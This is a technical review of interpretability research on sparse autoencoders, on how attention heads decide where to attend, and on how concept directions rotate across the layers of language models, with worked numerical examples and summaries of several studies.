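Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation between effective rank and dead latents across activations but say the causal mechanism is unresolved. Effective rank can't be the whole explanation, because the residual stream had almost the same effective rank at layers 15 and 23, yet with 32 active latents, 46% of latents died at layer 15 and only 0.3% at layer 23.

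To fix this, they start every latent in the directions where the activations vary most. They project the random decoder directions onto the subspace spanned by the top 768 singular directions and copy the result to the encoder. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has on average only 19% of its squared length in this subspace. After the projection it lies there entirely, although training can move it out again.

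The table compares this initialization with plain TopK and with the auxiliary loss for dead latents, on attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE had 32,768 latents with 50 active per token. The error is the mean squared error after normalization.

| Layer | Dead: plain TopK | Dead: auxiliary loss | Dead: new initialization | Error: plain TopK | Error: auxiliary loss | Error: new initialization |
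|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 | 0.329 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.201 |

The new initialization improves greatly on plain TopK but only modestly on the auxiliary loss. At layer 7, it had a lower error than the auxiliary loss despite leaving far more latents dead. This suggests that many of the latents the auxiliary loss keeps alive contribute little to the reconstruction.

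In an SAE with a million latents, many latents still died with the new initialization alone. Reducing dead latents from 87% to under 1% also required a different optimizer, SparseAdam, which updates a latent's weights and momentum only when the latent is active. This prevents outdated momentum from causing a harmful jump when an inactive latent becomes active again.

The initialization makes little difference on the residual stream, or when training starts with many active latents and gradually reduces them. In that case, the directions drift out of the subspace early. But it sharply reduced the number of dead heads in Lorsa. It doesn't seem to make individual latents easier to interpret, since the SAEs trained with and without it scored nearly the same in a blind rating.

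## Which features make an attention head look where it looks?

Most dictionaries for attention outputs take the attention weights as given, so they don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. In the indirect object task, for example, the model gets the answer right because its name mover heads attend to "Mary". To explain this attention, researchers can split the QK circuit's comparison of two tokens into parts, using either SAE latents or the head's own weights.

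### From one score to pairs of latents

Take a head at position $t$ (the query side) that may attend to position $s$ (the key side). Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, its score before the softmax is

$$e_{t,s} = h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. An SAE writes each vector as $h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i + \varepsilon(h)$, where $b$ is the decoder bias and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Substituting this on both sides and multiplying out gives

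$$e_{t,s} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(h_t)\, f_j(h_s)\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \sum_i f_i(h_t)\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, b \;+\; \sum_j f_j(h_s)\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; b^\top W_{QK}\, b \;+\; E_{t,s},$$

where $E_{t,s}$ collects every term that contains an error. The number $d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$ depends only on the weights. It measures how strongly the head responds when latent $i$ is active at the query and latent $j$ at the key. In an induction head, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes it, this number should be large whenever "this token is X" on the query side meets "the previous token was X" on the key side, for every X.

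The numbers in this small example are invented. At the final "to", a name mover reads two query latents, "a name comes next" at strength 2 and "John is a repeat" at strength 1. On the key side, "this is a name" has strength 2 on both names, "this is John" has strength 1 on "John", and neither is active on "store". The head's weights for the four pairs, in the order of the table, are 1, 0.5, 0 and −3. Biases and errors are zero.

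| Query latent and key latent | "Mary" | "John" | "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a name comes next, this is a name | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| a name comes next, this is John | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| John is a repeat, this is a name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| John is a repeat, this is John | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weight after softmax | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

The largest term in a score can be a poor explanation of the attention. The first pair adds 4 to both names, so it does not affect how much attention one gets relative to the other. Without it, "Mary" would still get 7.4 times as much attention as "John", although "store" would tie with "Mary". The pair that favours "Mary" over "John" lowers John's score by 3 and leaves Mary's unchanged. Without that pair, "John" would get 73% of the attention.

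This happens because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. The second sum and the constant $b^\top W_{QK}\, b$ are equal for all keys, so they cancel. The third sum, which doesn't cancel, represents a preference for certain kinds of token, whatever the query is.

To account for layer normalization, researchers first apply its usual linear approximation to the decoder directions. Each key token still has its own scale, so the cancellation is only approximate. Many models also use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, so the same two latents can interact differently at different distances.

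### QK attributions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. They start with SAEs for the residual stream at every layer and build a graph of how latents in one layer influence latents in the next. (Anthropic's earlier graphs held attention patterns fixed and didn't explain them.) For each connection between two tokens, they calculate how much each head contributed. If latent $i$ at position $s$ influences latent $j$ of the next layer at position $t$, the contribution of head $m$ is

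$$f_i(h_s)\, f_j(h_t)\; A^{m}_{t,s}\; d_j^\top W_O^{m} W_V^{m}\, d_i.$$

They call this the head loading. They restrict connections to adjacent layers to keep the calculation manageable, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents. For the heads with the largest loadings, they expand the attention scores into pairs of latents, sort the pairs by size and read the labels. They then test the explanation by changing a latent's strength and checking whether the attention and the answer change as expected.

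In one of Kamath and colleagues' cases, Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when the colour is red. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. In the graph, a latent for plausible properties led to "Yes" and one for discordant statements led to "No". Both received strong input from "banana" latents and generic noun latents on the word "banana", and the differences between the two sets of inputs didn't explain the two outcomes.

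The difference was in the heads that carried this input. One group, called concordance heads, scored higher when "yellow" latents at the query met "banana" latents at the key, and lower when "red" met "banana". In a second group, the discordance heads, these effects were reversed. So the comparison takes place in the QK circuits, and a graph without them would miss it.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the "yellow" prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, strengthening one "red" latent and weakening one "yellow" latent. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums such as "18+5=23?". The relevant query latent there was active on numbers spaced 5 apart, and again there was no clear sign that the model had calculated the answer first.

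Other interventions had to be applied to many heads. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When the researchers removed the latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key side, the model gave generic aunts' names instead, but they had to do this in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

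The method explains attention scores one token pair at a time, so it doesn't directly explain how tokens compete for attention. Its output includes negative terms, such as the −3 in the example, but a person has to find them. Reconstruction error also limits what the method can explain. On one question, the heads matched a query latent for giving a multiple-choice answer with a "correct answer" latent on the right option. The researchers couldn't fully trace how the model had computed "correct answer", because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

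### Directions from the head's own weights

An SAE isn't the only way to split a score. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the QK matrix as a sum of simple matrices, and the score splits accordingly:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad e_{t,s} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k\cdot h_t)(v_k \cdot h_s).$$

The query directions $u_k$ are orthogonal to each other, and so are the key directions $v_k$. Each $u_k$ interacts only with its own $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The attention score is exactly the sum of these interactions, of which there are at most $d_{\text{head}}$ (64 in GPT-2 small).

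In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that a few of these terms usually account for the score. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 indirect object sentences and looked at cases where a head put over half its attention on one token. They treated the largest set of terms that summed to zero or less as noise. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three. A previous-token head mainly used one term, and S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. A duplicate-token head used many, because it has to compare whole tokens.

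This helps trace where a signal came from. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 directions, so many earlier heads seemed to contribute to name mover 9.9 that the known connections were hard to pick out. With only the selected directions, three of the four S-inhibition heads stood out. Subtracting a signal along one of the traced connections lowered the logit difference in almost every case they tested, and adding more of it raised the difference. These edits were tiny. When they changed only the input to one head, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999.

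In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied why singular vectors should correspond to features by adding an attention head to the 2022 toy model of superposition. They trained the head to attend when one feature was present at the query and another at the key. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along those features. They also proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

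The match is less straightforward with several pairs, because singular vectors are always orthogonal and features may not be. Suppose a head responds equally to two pairs, and the two features on each side are 60 degrees apart with unit directions $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$:

$$W_{QK} = x_1 y_1^\top + x_2 y_2^\top.$$

The query-side singular vectors then point along $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, with singular values of 1.5 and 0.5. Neither vector is one of the features. In the toy model, training avoided this by moving the features until the ones the head used were nearly orthogonal. This worked for 20 pairs in 50 dimensions. When the head needed more features than it had dimensions, some features had to share dimensions.

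Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues could not check directly whether singular vectors match them. They tested whether attention depends on only a few singular vectors, as it should if the vectors match features. In Pythia-160M, attention in the heads of the indirect object circuit typically depended on one to four, and this sparsity developed during training. It disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few dominant singular values do not explain it. The sparsity is still only indirect evidence that any particular direction is a feature.

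### From attention-causal communication to ACC++

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this approach into a more precise causal question. Given that a head attended to a token, which earlier components had to write into which directions for that to happen? Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest such set. Because the softmax is hard to split into parts, their poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* replaces it with relative attention, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens:

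$$\tilde e_{t,s} = e_{t,s} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r \neq s} e_{t,r}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head could attend to. This quantity is linear in the scores and is positive whenever the token gets more than $1/n$ of the attention. ACC also found control signals that produce attention sinks, where a head puts most of its weight on a token such as the first one instead of moving useful information.

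The linear replacement can give credit to signals that hardly change the attention weights. In the numerical example, Mary's relative attention is 3. If another pair of latents lowered the score of "store" from 0 to −10, Mary's relative attention would rise to 8, but her attention weight would only rise from 0.867 to 0.881, because "store" already had very little weight.

The successor, ACC++, works with the softmax itself. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe four steps:

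1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens on which it attends strongly.
2. Split the residual stream at the query into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, plus the token embedding.
3. Project each output onto each singular direction of the head. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the top down until the weight falls below a threshold, set at 1.5 to 2.5 times what uniform attention would give.

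The ranking uses integrated gradients, which averages a candidate's effect on the attention weight as all scores grow from zero to their actual values. The same procedure finds signals on the key side. ACC++ then moves to the heads that wrote the selected signals and repeats the search. The method needs one forward pass. It folds biases and RoPE into the input vectors so each head has a single QK matrix.

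ACC++ produced much smaller graphs than ACC. On the indirect object task, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 2B. The removal step guarantees that these signals matter for the head's attention, but not that they matter for the model's answer. However, ablating them changed performance on the task more than ablating random signals did.

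The signals show which cues name mover 9.9 uses to find the answer, which a list of heads can't show. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 uses this signal. When the right name comes first, the signal would point to the wrong person, and 9.9 relies instead on more general cues about sentence structure. This agrees well with the earlier SAE finding that GPT-2 small tracks whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

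Many signals are harder to describe. In an automatic test like those for SAE latents, a signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted its strongest examples better than random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The method will be less useful on larger models if this decline continues, but three models are too few to establish a trend. ACC++ also can't explain what caused an MLP to write a signal, although it can identify the MLP as the source.

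### Starting from a named feature

Contrastive covariance takes the opposite approach and begins with a property that the researcher already has in mind. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect a head's query vectors $q = W_Q h_t$ along with two sets of key vectors. The keys $k^+$ match the query on the chosen property and the keys $k^-$ don't, while everything else stays the same on average. They then calculate

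$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels, and what remains is due to the match. An SVD of $\Delta C$ shows how many dimensions the property takes up and which directions it uses on each side. In a toy model with two known properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions for both, but failed when the head had to store them in superposition.

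Lee and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. In one test, they gave Llama prompts that listed items of several kinds, such as fruits and vehicles, and then asked for one kind. The three heads that best picked out the right items used a single dimension for each of five categories. The researchers then swapped the category components of two tokens' keys, for example giving an animal the component of a fruit. Much of the attention moved with the component, and far less moved when they swapped random directions. Some attention did not move, so these heads must use other information too.

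In a second test, the model had to track which object was in which box. It can find the right box by the object's place in the list or by the object's identity. The place component took up two or three dimensions, and the identity component took up nine or ten. Swapping either component moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. These are good causal tests of where the heads attend, but they measured only attention, not the model's final answers.

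Lee and colleagues can also split each score into a part due to list position, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. If the position and identity subspaces overlap, the overlap is counted under whichever one they remove first. Their toy model shows another limitation: the head represented each independent component of a property separately, but the method returned the property as a whole because the researchers had defined it that way.

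### One head on broad text

Most of these experiments study a head on a single task, which can give a misleading idea of what the head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tool for examining heads on a wide range of text and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Earlier work studied one of Haiku's early heads because it helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to a previous one. On broad text, the head also attends from the second part of a year to the first (the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and between the parts of long words, as from "ability" to "interpret". Its query, key and output vectors form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so it looks clearly polysemantic.

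When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only to years up to 1986. Attributions on single examples didn't reveal this cutoff and suggested that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999.

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, by contrast, had no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples on broad text. The examples included dialogue and sentiment classification, and different latents were active in each. In all of them, the head attended to content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat. The latents for different kinds of relevant content were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one broad function, though they haven't been able to state it precisely enough to test.

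A narrow test can also find a real mechanism that covers only part of a head's behaviour. A third head attends from a country's name to a city that isn't in that country. In sentences that placed five cities in one country when one was actually elsewhere, the head attended most to the misplaced city 98% of the time. Its behaviour was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". This fitted the pattern because an earlier head had written Zambia latents at that "a", but the words alone didn't show it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

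### Latents or weights?

SAE latents are easier to name than singular directions because each latent has examples, and usually a label, before anyone looks at a head. The same latent can also appear in the explanations of many heads, while a singular direction belongs to one head and someone has to interpret it afterwards. But if "this is a name" is absorbed into a latent for one particular name, a head that attends to names in general will seem to respond to something else on that token. Contrastive covariance avoids labelling, but it only finds properties that somebody thought to test.

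The weight-based methods need much less compute than Kamath and colleagues' SAE-based approach. An SVD takes one calculation per head, and ACC++ then needs a single forward pass per prompt. Contrastive covariance needs a few thousand designed prompts for each property but no training. Kamath and colleagues' approach needs an SAE for every layer. Training these for a new model takes a lot of compute, though published SAE suites reduce the work for some open models.

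The SVD gives a more complete breakdown, since its terms add up to the exact attention score. With an SAE, the query and key sides each have latents, a bias and an error, so five of the nine kinds of term involve an uninterpretable error. But terms that add up exactly aren't necessarily meaningful, as the 60-degree example shows.

Both approaches have trouble with heads that apply one rule to many features. Describing an induction head takes either a separate pair of latents for every token it can match or a large share of the head's singular directions. Either way, researchers have to group the parts before they can see the rule. Luger and colleagues think some attention functions may need nearly all of a head's dimensions at once, and researchers have little experience interpreting such functions.

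## Does a concept keep the same direction from layer to layer?

Suppose a model detects in an early layer that a text is in French, and still represents this 15 layers later. Calling this the same concept at both layers could mean three things. The direction for French could be the same in both residual-stream vectors. The directions could differ but both respond to French text. Or the early representation could cause the later one, so that removing the first also removes the second.

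One of these can hold without the others. Two layers might each detect French directly from the words, so their French features would respond to the same inputs with no causal link between them. A direction could also stay the same while later layers use it for something else. Sameness of direction is the easiest of the three to test, since it only takes a cosine similarity. It would also be the most convenient if it held, because a single probe or steering vector would work at every layer.

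### How a running sum can turn a direction

Since whatever a layer writes stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, one might expect directions to stay put. However, researchers usually estimate a concept's direction from everything that distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it. In its simplest form, the estimate is a difference between two average activations:

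$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{no concept}].$$

If $w_\ell$ is what the next layer writes, the estimate after that layer is

$$v_{\ell+1} = v_\ell + \mathbb{E}[w_\ell \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[w_\ell \mid \text{no concept}].$$

The direction stays the same only if the layer writes the same thing on average with and without the concept, or writes more of $v_\ell$ itself. Neither is likely for a concept that the model uses. Once the model has detected French, for example, later layers add information that favours French words and grammar, and this becomes part of what distinguishes French text. Adding a vector at right angles to $v_\ell$ and 0.55 times as long turns the direction by 29 degrees.

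In this example, the original component keeps its old strength, but the vector has grown. Layer normalization rescales the whole vector, so the original component makes up a smaller share of the next layer's input. Later layers may also write other features partly along the original direction, which adds interference. An SAE trained on the later layer would receive only the sum, and it would tend to merge old and new parts that always occur together into one latent, as in feature absorption.

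### Three lenses for translating between layers

If directions move, comparing two layers requires some way to translate between them. The best-known translations all go from an intermediate layer to the last one, where the unembedding $W_U$ turns the vector into scores for tokens. They have the form

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the final layer normalization and the matrix $M_\ell$ translates layer $\ell$ into the coordinates of the last layer.

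The logit lens uses no translation at all, so $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix. It treats the intermediate vector as if it were the final one and lists the tokens that the model would then predict. This works reasonably well in late layers but tends to give meaningless lists in early ones. The tuned lens learns a separate map for each layer by training it to match the model's final output. (Researchers have also tried tuned-lens maps when training one SAE on all layers.)

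In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a third version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its map is not trained on the output. It measures how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ changes the final vectors, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \Big\rangle_{t' \ge t}.$$

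Here $L$ is the last layer, $t$ and $t'$ are token positions, and the angle brackets stand for the average. The average covers the same position and all later ones, so the lens detects words that the model may output at some point, not only the next token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token at layer $\ell$, and this direction can be different at every layer.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of the copied sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it gave the next piece of the sentence. The logit lens found much the same kind of content, but less reliably in early layers. The tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, because its training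 rewards predicting the output from whatever information is available.

The Jacobian lens has limits as a translator. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, it covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the directions it identifies account for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream. It also gives an average effect, which may be wrong for a particular text.

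Steering vectors added at different layers can have similar effects on the final layer whether or not they point in the same direction, so a causal translation can find similarities that a direct comparison would miss. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) added steering vectors at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the average shift each one caused in the final layer. The shifts from vectors added before the last layer had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, while the shift from a vector added at the last layer had a similarity of about 0.21 to the others.

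### Whole sets of concepts turn together

The lenses suggest that directions move but don't measure how far. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured this in small models of the same type as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. The measurements come from the five usable models produced by nine training runs that differed only in their random seed.

The concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next, and they turned together, so a single rotation described the movement of the whole set. To check that this wasn't an artefact of fitting a flexible rotation to a few concepts, Oskin fitted the rotation to about 250,000 ordinary residual-stream vectors, without using the concepts. This rotation predicted the concepts' directions at the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they hadn't moved. A rotation fitted on one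 set of inputs kept 98 to 99% of its accuracy on another, so the turning doesn't depend much on the text.

The explanation starts with a linear approximation of what a layer writes, $w \approx Ah$. A concept direction $v$ then becomes $(I + A)v$, and the matrix $I + A$ can be split into a rotation and a stretch. If $A$ is symmetric, there is only a stretch (as long as no direction gets flipped). If it is antisymmetric, there is a rotation. In two dimensions, for example,

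$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.55 \\ 0.55 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns every vector by about 29 degrees and makes it 14% longer. A real layer has no reason to be symmetric, because it reads from the stream with one set of weights and writes to it with another. The measured responses were almost as asymmetric as a random matrix, at 0.68 on a scale where a random matrix scores 0.71. On this account, no special mechanism moves the concepts. Turning is what one would expect from a layer that wasn't trained to avoid it.

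The model doesn't seem to need fixed directions either. Oskin also trained models with a fixed rotation inserted partway through, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. This fits the earlier argument that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

However, the shared rotation doesn't explain how the model reaches its answer. Between layers 8 and 11, where most predictions form, the best rotation accounted for only 38% of the change in the residual-stream vectors. The late MLPs mostly added the answer as new content. With the logit lens, the final prediction became the top token for good at layer 9.2 on average, and only at the last layer for 39% of positions. The logit lens therefore shows little in early layers partly because the directions differ there and partly because the model hasn't computed the answer yet.

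*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, November 2026) provides evidence from larger models. It studied mathematical concepts such as "group", "ring" and "metric space" in four open models, including 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. For each concept, another language model wrote up to 90 short texts. The concept's direction was the average activation at the last token of these texts, minus the average over all concepts.

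The cosine similarity between a concept's directions at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. Gangloff also made 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole collection. Their directions drifted at the same rate, so the drift is a property of the residual stream and not of mathematical concepts. A similarity of 0.9 between adjacent layers is therefore no evidence that a model is carrying a concept forward, since an arbitrary average of activations gives the same result.

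The relations between concepts hardly changed. If the directions for "ring" and "field" are close at one layer, they are about equally close at another. Across all pairs of concepts, the similarities at one layer had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with those at another. A shared rotation would produce this pattern, because it changes every direction but preserves the angles between them.

A test on held-out concepts supports the idea of a shared transformation. Gangloff fitted an angle-preserving map between two layers on three quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the directions of the rest. For adjacent layers, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the true directions, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 without the map. For layers four apart, the map raised the similarity from 0.58–0.79 to 0.79–0.91. These results are close to Oskin's $R^2$ of 0.93, which corresponds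 to a cosine of about 0.96 for vectors of equal length.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.98 to 0.99. The directions at every layer come from the same texts, so accidents of wording can make the layers look more alike. The directions are also fairly noisy, with a reliability of about 0.70 when estimated from separate halves of the texts. Simple word counts captured how closely the mathematical concepts were related at least as well as the model's activations did, so some of the stable structure may come from the texts' vocabulary.

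The drift varies with depth. In all four models, the similarities between layers formed three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the depth. The Jacobian lens also gave three blocks in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with boundaries at about 38% and 92%. The Jacobian lens analysis compared layers by the relations between token directions instead of the directions themselves, so its blocks may not correspond to those in the other four models.

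### The zone where a concept forms

A concept might still settle into a fixed direction once the model has finished computing it. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) looked for this in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The study covered 17 concepts, including negation, sentiment and deception. It used about 250 pairs of sentences for each concept, with only one sentence in each pair expressing it.

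At each layer, Henry measured how well the two groups of sentences separate by dividing the distance between their average activations by their typical spread. This score rises and falls with depth. Each peak marks a zone in which the concept forms, and the low points between peaks are the zone boundaries. Concepts had an average of 2.2 zones per model, and a concept's zones together cover all the layers.

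A concept's directions at the first and last layers of a zone had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. The similarity was below 0.5 for 91.5% of model-concept combinations. To find out how much of this difference could be noise, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had an average similarity of 0.970, a noise floor far above 0.285.

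The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the noise floor was measured at the layer where the concept separates best, and estimates from the first layer of a zone are noisier. The 0.285 figure also depends on where the boundaries fall, since the direction has fewer layers in which to turn in a short zone. Henry acknowledges both problems but thinks noise is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The largest single-layer step within a zone depends much less on the boundaries. On average, the cosine similarity across that step was about 0.62, a turn of roughly 52 degrees.

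The paper's first version, from May 2026, stated that a concept's direction then stays stable through the remaining layers. The revised version, from August, withdraws this claim because the study only measured one further step. That measurement also needed correcting, because in 493 of 1,091 cases the zone ended at the last layer, so the calculation compared that layer with itself and returned a similarity of 1. In the other 598 cases, the average similarity was 0.828, a turn of about 34 degrees. This is smaller than the largest turns within a zone but at least as large as an average step in Oskin's models, so it is weak evidence that directions settle.

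The revision also withdraws the claim that waiting for a direction to settle has practical value. Henry removed concept directions during the forward pass and measured how well the concept still separated at the final layer. Removing them just after each zone worked better than removing them at the peaks in 69% of cases. But the layer after a zone is never earlier than the peak, and a later removal leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the concept. The original control for depth didn't rule out this effect, because it compared removal at several layers with removal at a single, usually shallower, layer. When the number of layers and their depth were matched, removing the settled directions was more effective in only 53% of cases, which is no better than chance.

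The directions carry the concept at the layers where they were estimated. Removing them reduced the separation by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The revised paper no longer supports the idea of a special layer at which a concept reaches its permanent direction.

### Do the measurements agree?

Oskin's figure of 29 degrees for one layer corresponds to a cosine of 0.87, almost the same as Gangloff's 0.88 to 0.90. Comparing either with Henry's 0.285 requires an assumption about how changes in direction add up over many layers.

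Suppose each turn goes into a new dimension, at right angles to all the earlier ones. Every turn by an angle $\theta$ then multiplies the component along the original direction by $\cos\theta$, relative to the vector's length. After $n$ layers, the similarity to the original direction is

$$(\cos\theta)^n.$$

Ten turns of 29 degrees would leave a cosine similarity of $0.875^{10} \approx 0.26$ with the original direction. This drop can happen without the model erasing anything. If each turn comes from adding a component at right angles to the vector, as in the French example, the vector ends up 3.8 times as long and still contains the original component at full strength.

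Other assumptions about the turns give very different similarities. If all the turns were in the same plane and direction, their angles would add up, and after three turns the total would be 87 degrees and the similarity 0.05. If each layer undid the previous turn, the similarity would never fall below 0.87. Unrelated planes are a reasonable guess in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but none of these studies establishes that the turns are in unrelated planes.

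*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), a fourth study, measured similarity at more than one distance, using steering vectors for risk-taking in four chat models with 28 to 34 layers. Most of the vectors came from contrasting pairs of conditions, such as instructions to take risks or avoid them. The table compares the calculation with the measured similarities.

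| Layers apart | Calculated from 29-degree turns | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 to 0.90 (Gangloff) |
| 2 | 0.76 | about 0.5 (Kocielnik and colleagues) |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.58 to 0.79 (Gangloff) |
| 8 | 0.34 | close to chance (Kocielnik and colleagues) |

The calculation fits the mathematical concepts fairly well but not the risk-taking directions, which turn much faster. Their similarity of 0.5 after two layers corresponds to a turn of about 45 degrees per layer. At that rate, the similarity after eight layers would be only 0.06, so the two risk-taking figures are at least consistent with each other.

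The match between 0.26 and Henry's 0.285 is probably partly luck, because the zones don't all span ten layers and 0.285 is an average over models with very different depths. GPT-2 small is a better comparison because it has the same basic design as Oskin's models, and Henry found an average similarity of only 0.10 across a zone in it. A 12-layer model has at most 11 steps between layers, and 11 turns of 29 degrees in unrelated planes would leave a similarity of 0.23. Either directions turn faster in GPT-2 small than in Oskin's models, or successive turns go partly the same way, or noise in the first layer of each zone lowers the measured similarity.

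The methods differ too. Oskin reports the turn shared by a whole set of concepts, while the other studies compare individual directions. Gangloff subtracts the average of all the concepts. Henry contrasts matched sentences and ignores the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no movement. The studies also disagree on how depth matters. Henry found that directions turn faster per layer in shallow models, but they turn at nearly the same rate in Oskin's 12-layer models and Gangloff's much deeper ones. The studies do support the conclusion that directions are usually similar one layer apart and often very different ten layers apart, but they don't establish a single rate of turning for all transformers.

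### Directions that move less

One direction that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, RISK-PERSONA, barely followed the pattern. Its versions 14 to 16 layers apart still had a similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5, while the other directions were near chance at that distance. The researchers built it by describing a "risk-seeking and bold" character and averaging the model's activations over its responses. Most of the other directions came from a single token at the end of a prompt. Averaging over many tokens may remove whatever is specific to one position and leave something more persistent, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

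A stronger exception comes from steering vectors meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared three vectors for Gemma 3 12B, built from different kinds of cue and taken from layers between 12 and 41. The cosine similarities between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. Two random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, as would a direction compared with its starting position after 29 turns of 29 degrees.

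These vectors might share a component that has little to do with any one cue. Gangloff found something like this within single layers, where directions for unrelated mathematical concepts had similarities of about 0.7 to 0.8 until the average over all concepts was subtracted. But a fourth vector for Gemma, built from another cue, didn't align with the other three, so a component common to all such vectors can't fully explain the alignment. Some directions in a residual stream can persist over dozens of layers, though most of the measured ones change.

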